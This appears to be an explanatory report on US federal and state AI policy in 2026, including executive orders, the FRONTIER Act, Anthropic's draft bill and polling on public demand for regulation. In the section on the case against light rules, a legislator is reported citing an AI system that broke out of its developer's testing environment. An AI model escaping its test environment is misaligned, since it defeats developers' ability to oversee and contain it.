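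Dislike of AI has the most direct evidence, but the Annenberg figures cover past regulation and AI's overall impact, so they do not test the link in the CBS poll. CBS could test much of that link with the answers it already has, by comparing doubters with others in the same party and leaving out people who always clicked the first answer.

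## What the federal government did before and after the poll

When YouGov began interviewing people for CBS News on May 13, 2026, the US had few federal rules specific to AI, and President Trump's stated policy was to keep regulation light. Since then his administration has created a voluntary and mostly secret review of the most advanced models. Congress has debated several AI bills but has not passed a general AI law.

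### Federal policy on the day of the poll

In January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. *President Trump Issues Executive Order* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists later actions that year, including an AI Action Plan in July, which called for cutting regulation, and the Genesis Mission in November, a program to use AI in scientific research.

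An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. A president can use one to direct how officials exercise powers that Congress has given them, but not to repeal a state law or, without a statute behind it, to impose duties on companies. Trump had to work within that limit on December 11, 2025, when he signed an order against state AI laws that he considered excessive. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he gave officials four main tasks:

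- The Justice Department was to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of onerous state laws. States on the list would lose some federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed, and other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
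- Two presidential advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI.

The order pressured states and required nothing of AI companies. A state willing to lose the money could keep its law unless Congress, a court, or a federal agency with the necessary power overrode it. By early June the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI challenging Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

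Older federal laws also apply to AI. A scammer who clones someone's voice to get money commits wire fraud, and a company that lies about what its chatbot can do may be guilty of deceptive business practices. Prosecutors and regulators can punish such conduct after it happens, but these laws don't require developers to test a model before releasing it.

Congress had passed one notable AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to prepare, so the removal requirement took effect four days after the CBS interviews ended. The law firm Steptoe's June tracker of AI legislation (Steptoe, 2026) showed that another bill, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue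 the people responsible, had passed only the Senate. The August edition still listed the TAKE IT DOWN Act as the only enacted law, though the tracker covers only selected topics.

### How a planned safety review became voluntary

For a few weeks in May 2026, stricter federal oversight of AI seemed possible. On May 4, nine days before the poll's interviews began, *The New York Times* reported that the administration was considering an order that could have several agencies test new models for safety. The options included a formal government review. Some officials preferred a system that would give the government first access to new models but no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Officials were also discussing a separate framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI for use by federal, state and local governments.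 That work began before the release of Anthropic's Mythos model set off a cybersecurity panic, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

The strongest public hint came on May 6, when Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a process for releasing models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a new drug off the market until the manufacturer shows it is safe and effective. A similar rule for AI would have reversed the administration's earlier policy.

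The plan soon became weaker. Earlier drafts would have required companies to give the government early access, and some officials wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* describes a later draft with only voluntary vetting. One version had a 90-day review period, which some companies wanted to shorten, according to a CNN report cited in the Times of Oman's *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026).

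Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. This account comes from *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump said he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead in AI (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

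The CBS respondents therefore answered after Hassett's remark and before Trump's reversal. Those who followed the news closely had more reason to expect strict federal review than at any earlier point in Trump's second term. Most probably didn't follow it that closely, though CBS News did not ask whether they did.

### The order of June 2

On June 2 Trump signed a scaled-back version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with three main steps:

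1. The government runs classified tests of how well a model can carry out or defend against cyberattacks. If the model passes a certain threshold, the director of the National Security Agency can designate it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do.

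The order does not specify what happens if officials find a model dangerous, and it expressly does not authorize a mandatory license or approval for new models. It also concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was useless to hackers would not qualify for the review even if it gave teenagers harmful advice or helped employers discriminate.

The administration said on August 3 that it had finished the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. More than ten companies discussed it at the White House on August 4. 高 reports that officials left open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, out of the testing for the time being,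 and that it was unclear after the meeting whether the framework was final. The White House still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Secrecy about the tests has some justification, since a published list of dangerous abilities and thresholds could help attackers or let developers train models to score just below the thresholds. The case for withholding the names of participating companies seems weaker, because without them outsiders cannot tell whether the framework is working.

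The government has also forced companies to act. In mid-June, 高 reports, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials had to approve each partner's access. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the result a "soft compliance system", in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a threat to national security. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) likewise describes the June order as voluntary in form but backed by substantial new institutions.

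These interventions show that the government can stop a model under existing law. Five Democratic senators complained about them and asked the White House to explain its standards for evaluating models and its reasons for the restrictions on Anthropic.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI bill in Congress began as a broad draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and two colleagues from each party introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

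The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer's duties would grow with its size. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every developer would have to publish a report on its model's abilities and risks and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it and be audited every year. For the largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed outside organization would continuously assess whether the company was keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low.

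Penalties for breaking these rules could reach $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for one violation that lasted a year. A company just over the threshold for the top tier averages about $1.7 billion in annual revenue, so that fine could cost it more than a fifth of a year's revenue. A much bigger company could absorb it far more easily.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with new findings. Ignoring such an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

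The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies "catastrophic" only to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve a model that helps create certain weapons, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Job losses, discrimination and most fraud fall outside this definition. Even if the bill worked perfectly, it would do little for respondents who had those harms in mind when they read "appropriate ways."

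Another weakness of the bill is that officials could raise its computing-power threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the rules, and only Congress could bring them back in. Congress would also have to wait up to a year after the bill became law for the first safety plans and audits.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the bill a mixed verdict in the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

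Senators have worked on a separate draft bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and to give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also override state AI laws. A duty of care could cover more everyday harms than the FRONTIER Act does, depending on how Congress defined it.

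### The bill Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions, and the table compares them with those of the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
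| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| Harm that justifies blocking | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Outside evaluators | Need a government license | Register with the government and certify themselves |
| Deadline for evaluators to report an imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
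| State laws overridden | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Some laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

The difference over blocking matters most when time is short. The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model and justify the decision to a judge afterward, while Anthropic's draft would require it to persuade the judge first. Anthropic's approach would better protect developers against a mistaken or politically motivated order, but a model that someone was using to attack a power grid could keep running while lawyers prepared the case.

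Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI objected that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim writes that the draft would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The June directive helps explain why, since the draft would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause that would make its emergency orders the only federal means of restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Part of Hashim's objection may therefore apply to the bill he prefers, although that bill gives the government a faster replacement.

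Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put some of the company's published ideas into legislative language for a few offices and left out other things the company wanted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cimino in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and answers that offering lawmakers a weak template is a bad sign about what the company would accept. Anthropic conceded to lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

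### Help for workers who lose their jobs

Neither of Trump's two orders offers anything to people who lose work because of AI. The June order expands a federal hiring program, but only for cybersecurity specialists. The Great American AI Act draft covered workforce development and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but none of the FRONTIER Act's nine sections concerns employment. Steptoe tracked a separate group of bills on AI and employment, and none had become law by early August.

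People who lose their jobs to AI can still use the same programs as anyone else who is laid off, mainly unemployment insurance. These programs do little to help the young people whom firms have been slower to hire, because a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance.

### What the states have done

State governments have gone further, though the poll's question about "U.S. government policy" doesn't directly cover their actions. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all regulate the safety of the most advanced models. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wrote its clause on state rules with these three laws in mind.

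States can also sue under general laws. According to Tech Policy Press, Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on October 14, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable state laws and laws that protect minors, so it probably wouldn't prevent such suits.

### The case for light rules and the case against

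In the December 2025 order, Trump wrote that the US is in a race with adversaries "for supremacy" in AI, and that to win, its companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". China is the obvious rival. He made three complaints about state laws: fifty different sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; some laws, such as Colorado's, push ideological bias into AI models; and some regulate business beyond the state's borders.

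Members of both parties share the complaint about fifty sets of rules. Trahan said the FRONTIER Act would give developers "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But a national standard can be strict or lenient, so this complaint doesn't justify lenient rules. The point about China is a better argument for leniency, because the US could lose its lead if a rule delayed every American model by months. The strength of that argument depends on the rule. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties would fall on a handful of companies that can easily afford an auditor, and the administration accepted delay in June when it thought the danger was great enough.

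Critics say that waiting is the greater danger. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said that frontier models could cause serious chaos and harm without adequate regulation. His Republican co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The five Democratic senators who wrote to the White House argued that Americans and AI companies need clear, public rules instead of the administration's changing directives.

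Many critics also oppose overriding state laws before Congress has passed something at least as strong. Anthropic took that position too, according to an August report. A federal minimum would let California add stricter rules, but the bills in Congress would bar them on some subjects, so a weak federal law could leave Californians with less protection than they have now. Opposition to the draft Great American AI Act came from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), so the objections did not all come from people who wanted stricter rules.

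### Which doubts the record supports

Trump had a clear policy of removing obstacles to AI and discouraging state rules. But Congress has so far passed no general AI law, as a doubtful respondent might have expected, and federal policy on jobs lost to AI barely exists. Someone could therefore doubt federal policy because they think it is too weak, pursues the wrong goal or doesn't exist. The last reason is mistaken if taken literally, but closer to the truth for binding rules.

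The record best supports the second reason. The main federal safety measure is voluntary, covers only cyber risks, excludes open-weight models and has no published standards. The June interventions are evidence against that reason, but they depended on officials' judgment about particular models, and companies and the public cannot rely on officials to judge the same way next time.

Whether federal policy pursues the wrong goal depends on how much regulation a person considers appropriate. People who want strict rules will object to the campaign against state laws, and people who fear an overbearing government will object to officials deciding who may use GPT-5.6.

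Some evidence also supports the third of the public who expected the government to succeed. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which sets criminal penalties for one plainly inappropriate use. The administration went from opposing most AI regulation to restricting individual models within about six months, and three Republicans and three Democrats agreed on a detailed safety bill. Those who expected success may also be thinking of later years.

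Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump would still have to sign any new law unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.

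## Why people who doubt the government still ask it for rules

Wanting the government to restrict or regulate AI is common, even in a public that mostly doubts government policy will work. In the CBS News poll, 67% doubted that it would ensure appropriate use of AI. On May 15, the last day of interviews for that poll, Fox News began a survey of 1,002 registered voters. Forty percent called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). If all adults felt as those voters did, at least 44% of the public considered regulation urgent while doubting that government policy would work (77 + 67 − 100).

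### How many people want rules

People's answers depend heavily on the alternatives pollsters offer. In February CBS News asked whether government policy should promote the use and development of AI, restrict it, or take no position. Fifty percent chose restrict, 18% promote and 32% no position. "Restrict" is a strong word and applied to use as well as development, so someone who wanted safety tests but no limits on ordinary use may have chosen "no position". In March CBS News again found more support for restricting AI than for promoting it, especially among people who expected it to reduce jobs.

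Support is higher when the question is about regulation. In both the Quinnipiac University Poll and the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, about seven in ten respondents wanted the government to do more. In the May Fox News poll, 80% of voters said regulation should put protecting the public first, and 19% said it should put promoting innovation first. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of 5,154 adults surveyed online in July wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. That sample was not random, but its result falls within the range of the others.

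Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In February, 63% said so in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), while 19% called the pace about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were unsure. In September, Labow reports, 64% told AP-NORC that development was too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. That month CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. People who want slower development do not necessarily want rules, because they might prefer companies to slow down by themselves.

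Democrats and Republicans differ less on what the rules should be than on whether enough has happened already. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, and in the Fox News poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public first. The gap was wider, at 22 points, both on whether the government had done too little (80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey) and on whether AI was developing too fast (76% and 54% in the AP-NORC poll). The last two questions are about events under a Republican president, which may be why they divide the parties more.

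Most heavy users of AI also want more regulation. Sixty-three percent of people who had used it many times in the past month told Annenberg that the government had done too little, compared with 71% of those who had not used it at all.

### Does doubt make the demand irrational?

Someone could object that anyone who expects the government to fail should not want it to regulate. The objection depends on three premises:

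1. People who doubt government policy think that any rules it made would fail.
2. Rules that fail to ensure appropriate use do little good.
3. That little good is not worth what the rules cost.

Some people doubt the government because they expect Congress to stay deadlocked, and they can still want it to act. But expecting inaction can't explain all of the doubt, because in Pew's February survey the share with little confidence in the government to regulate AI *effectively* was also 67%. Many people apparently want rules even though they think the government would handle them badly.

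Whether that makes sense depends on the other two premises. Suppose AI would do harm worth *L* without rules, and rules costing *c* would prevent a share *q* of that harm. The rules are worth having if:

*q* × *L* > *c*

Someone who doubts that policy will "make sure" AI is used appropriately need only believe that *q* is less than 1. If she thinks the rules would prevent a tenth of the harm, she should still want them as long as the harm is more than ten times as large as the rules' downsides. Her doubt makes the rules less valuable, but the more harm she expects, the less effective they need to be for her to want them. That fits Annenberg's finding that people who expect AI to be very bad for the country are the most likely to say the government has done too little.

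Someone can trust the government less than AI companies and still have good reason to want regulation. In Pew's survey, 67% of people lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. But regulators usually check companies' work rather than take it over, so they can help even if they are less competent. If a company misses half of the dangerous flaws in its models, and an inspector misses three-quarters of the flaws that remain, 37.5% get through instead of 50%. The inspection helps unless the company relies on it and becomes careless.

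That exception matters. Rules can create a false sense of safety, protect big companies from small competitors, or give officials a power they abuse. A person who expects such effects to outweigh the benefits should reject regulation, and for that person the objection is correct. Few people seem to hold this view. Other polls give shares about as small as the 8% who told Annenberg that the government had done too much:

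- In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 8.7% of adults chose "do nothing" from seven ideas for state or federal policymakers.
- Eight percent of likely voters preferred no regulation of AI systems to mandatory guardrails, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), from an advocacy group that wants the government to control the risks of advanced AI.
- About one in ten registered voters told Fox News in December 2025 that AI should not be regulated at all, according to Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

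Indifference is more common than opposition, judging by the 32% who told CBS News that policy should take no position.

In CBS polls, Democrats were the group most doubtful of the government in May (80%) and had been the most in favor of restricting AI in February (59%). If people reasoned as the objection recommends, the most doubtful group would have been the least in favor. Independents were almost as doubtful as Democrats (76%), but 49% wanted restriction, about the same as the 45% of Republicans, even though only 47% of Republicans were doubtful. Doubt about the government does not seem to reduce support for restricting AI, though it is not reliably associated with more support either.

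### Distrust and regulation in other countries

Economists comparing countries have studied a similar puzzle, which is why people would give more power to the state where they trust it less. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) found that countries with less trust tend to regulate more. The correlation is strong, and it holds for trust in other people, corporations and political institutions, and for regulation of products, labor and court procedures.

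The economists explain this with a model in which distrust of businesses creates the demand for regulation. It works in four steps:

1. People grow up to be either civic or uncivic, and then choose between starting a business and doing routine work.
2. Uncivic business owners harm others, by polluting for example. Civic owners do not.
3. The community restricts who can start a business if it expects enough harm from uncivic owners.
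4. Officials enforce the restrictions, and uncivic officials demand bribes.

In a town with 100 factory owners, inspecting all of them may cost more than it saves if only 5 would dump waste in the river. If 60 would, inspection may be worthwhile even when half the inspectors take bribes, because the honest half could still stop about 30 of the dumpers. So the townspeople can know that many inspectors are corrupt and still vote for inspections.

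The model has two stable outcomes. Where people expect others to be civic, they want few rules, officials have few chances to take bribes, and people benefit from being civic. Where they expect others not to be civic, they want heavy regulation, which spreads corruption and gives fewer people reason to become civic, so the distrust continues.

The economists also tested the model with surveys of individuals and changes in opinion during the transition from socialism. They found that people in low-trust countries want more government intervention even though they know their government is corrupt. This result is the most relevant to AI because it shows that wanting rules from a government one doubts is not unique to Americans or to new technology.

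The rest of the theory carries over less well. Correlations between countries can reflect differences in wealth or legal history, and the model implies that distrust and regulation each affect the other, so the correlation doesn't measure how much distrust raises demand for regulation. In the model, regulators are corrupt, while many Americans may expect their government to do nothing or not to understand AI. The public may be able to shame or replace a corrupt inspector, but that doesn't help if Congress never passes a law to enforce. AI could also do harm without uncivic behavior, if a well-meaning company loses control of a model.

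The closest American test of whether distrust drives the demand for rules comes from a reversal in the parties' confidence in AI. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, according to Rutgers. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. Yet Democrats were only 5 points more likely than Republicans to want strict regulation, a much smaller gap than we would expect if distrust were the main source of the demand. Since 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, at least 13% must have both wanted it and been confident in AI (56 + 57 − 100). Confidence in AI is not the same as trust in the companies, so the test is loose, but it suggests that many people want rules for a powerful technology even when they expect it to be used well.

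### Does the demand survive when people hear the costs?

Support for regulation means little if it disappears when people learn what they might give up. Several pollsters have included a tradeoff in the question. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), on the Axios Harris poll, reports that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right, even if that delayed breakthroughs. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

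| Poll | Cost named | For caution or rules | For speed or against rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 2025 | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Losing ground to countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| AI Policy Institute (advocacy group), June 2026: formal safety review | Red tape, slower innovation, too much official control | 65% | 19% |
| AI Policy Institute (advocacy group), June 2026: shared international standards | Slower progress while China continues | 55% | 26% |
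| Rutgers, July 2026 | Less innovation | 59% | 25% |

A majority chose caution every time. The two Fox News polls also suggest that mentioning China makes little difference. About 80% chose caution in December, when the alternative was staying ahead of China, and 80% chose protecting the public in May, when the alternative was innovation. One reason may be that few people think AI will help against China. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 5% expected AI to have a positive effect on US competition with China, 43% expected a negative effect, and 30% were unsure. That question is ambiguous, though, since "negative" could mean either that the US will lose or that the rivalry will get worse.

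Hearing about drawbacks does seem to reduce support somewhat. In the AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 82% to 86% agreed with each of three statements presented without drawbacks, such as that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Support for six policies presented with arguments on both sides ranged from 55% to 70%. Some of that difference reflects people's tendency to agree with any statement, and the policies differed from the statements. Still, the lower range is a better guide to opinion after a debate. Even these figures may be too high, because the poll comes from an advocacy group that chose both the topics and the arguments.

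Gallup's 2025 research had a sponsor with opposite interests, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which promotes American competitiveness in technology. It found that Americans want the country to advance in AI and also want to keep rules for safety and data security. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of adults considered it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Since about eight in ten said so about human control, at least three in ten must have rated both control and innovation highly important. People could rate every goal as important, so the poll shows which goals have the widest support but not what people would give up for them.

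Hearing about a drawback is also much easier than living with it. None of these pollsters asked whether people would accept lower wages, or wait years longer for a treatment that AI might find. The choices were uneven too. The Axios Harris poll asked people to choose between getting AI right "the first time" and making mistakes along the way, and few people would favor an option that mentions mistakes.

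Support for stopping AI altogether is weaker and depends on whether people can choose something milder. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that has campaigned for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of adults favored an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. In the AI Policy Institute poll, people preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails to a ban by 66% to 21%. When Verasight let people choose as many ideas as they liked, 17.7% chose a ban on using AI. Most supporters of a pause therefore seem to want strong action of some kind, and would settle for rules. CBS News likewise found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

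People also disagree about what the government should do. No idea in the Verasight survey had majority support. The most popular was taxing AI companies and data centers to pay every American a dividend (39.9%), followed by free retraining (37.3%), easier access to unemployment benefits (36.3%) and ending tax breaks for data centers (35.9%). The list didn't include safety testing, so we can't compare its popularity with that of these ideas. The results do suggest that some of what people want from the government is money and help finding work, which the main federal proposals on AI safety would not provide.

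The public seems to want stricter testing of AI than it has gotten. President Trump chose a voluntary safety review of the most advanced models eight days before interviews began for the AI Policy Institute poll. In that poll, 65% preferred a required review and 22% a voluntary one. Among Republicans, the split was 62% to 24%.

### Whom people hold responsible

Americans want the government to act on AI, but they think the tech industry should share the responsibility. In the May Fox News poll, 54% of voters said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, 51% said the same of the federal government, and 39% said so of state governments. Voters could name more than one, and the 3-point difference between industry and the federal government could be due to chance.

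When people have to choose who should oversee AI, more choose government than industry. In a December Fox News poll, 28% of voters chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Industry came first only because support for government was split among three options, which together had 61%. In the AI Policy Institute poll, which offered only two choices, 62% wanted the government to set and check safety standards and 24% wanted companies to do it.

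People can hold companies responsible without trusting them. Someone can think a chemical company is responsible for cleaning up a spill and still want an inspector to watch. In the Fox News poll, some voters may have had this kind of responsibility in mind, while others may have trusted the industry's expertise. In December, women and younger voters were more inclined than men and older voters to leave oversight to the industry, but they were also more likely to favor careful development.

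More people prefer federal to state leadership on AI regulation, but many are unsure. In the spring, 52% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the federal government should take the lead, 15% said the states and 33% were not sure. The AI Policy Institute found that half of likely voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law. Another 20% would let states set their own rules without that condition, and 16% would not let them regulate AI at all. So a preference for federal leadership does not imply support for stopping states from regulating while Congress does nothing, which is close to what the president has tried to do.

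Some people would look beyond government and industry. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute survey most often chose international scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations to decide how advanced AI develops, with technology companies fourth. But voters were almost evenly split on working with other governments in a May Fox News poll, with 51% saying the US should coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% preferring that it act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination and six in ten Republicans opposed it.

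### AI in the November 2026 midterms

People can sincerely want rules even if the issue has little effect on how they vote. An issue changes an election when enough voters care about it more than other issues and see a difference between the candidates on it.

AI became a campaign issue largely through data centers, which Ortutay and Sanders described in October as prominent in major races. The share of adults who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people both times, so the rise reflects changed opinions rather than a different sample. Opposition rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. Over the same months, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI hardly changed.

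Majorities of both parties opposed local data centers, so a candidate of either party could campaign against them. Most voters had little reason to prefer one party on AI as a whole. In the AP-NORC poll six weeks before the election, almost as many adults trusted one party more on AI as trusted the other. A larger share trusted neither Democrats nor Republicans, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally.

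Democrats then won control of both chambers of Congress, but these polls contain no evidence that AI was the reason. Many voters were already unhappy with the economy under President Trump, and those who feared losing their jobs to AI might have voted against his party anyway. A local fight over a data center could still have decided a close race without showing up in national polls. A pollster would need to ask voters in districts with such fights how much the issue mattered to them, and compare voters who were otherwise alike.

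AI may matter more in later elections. In June, 74% of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI would become a more important political issue, and 15% said it would become less important. They were predicting politics in general and did not have to say whether AI would change their own vote.
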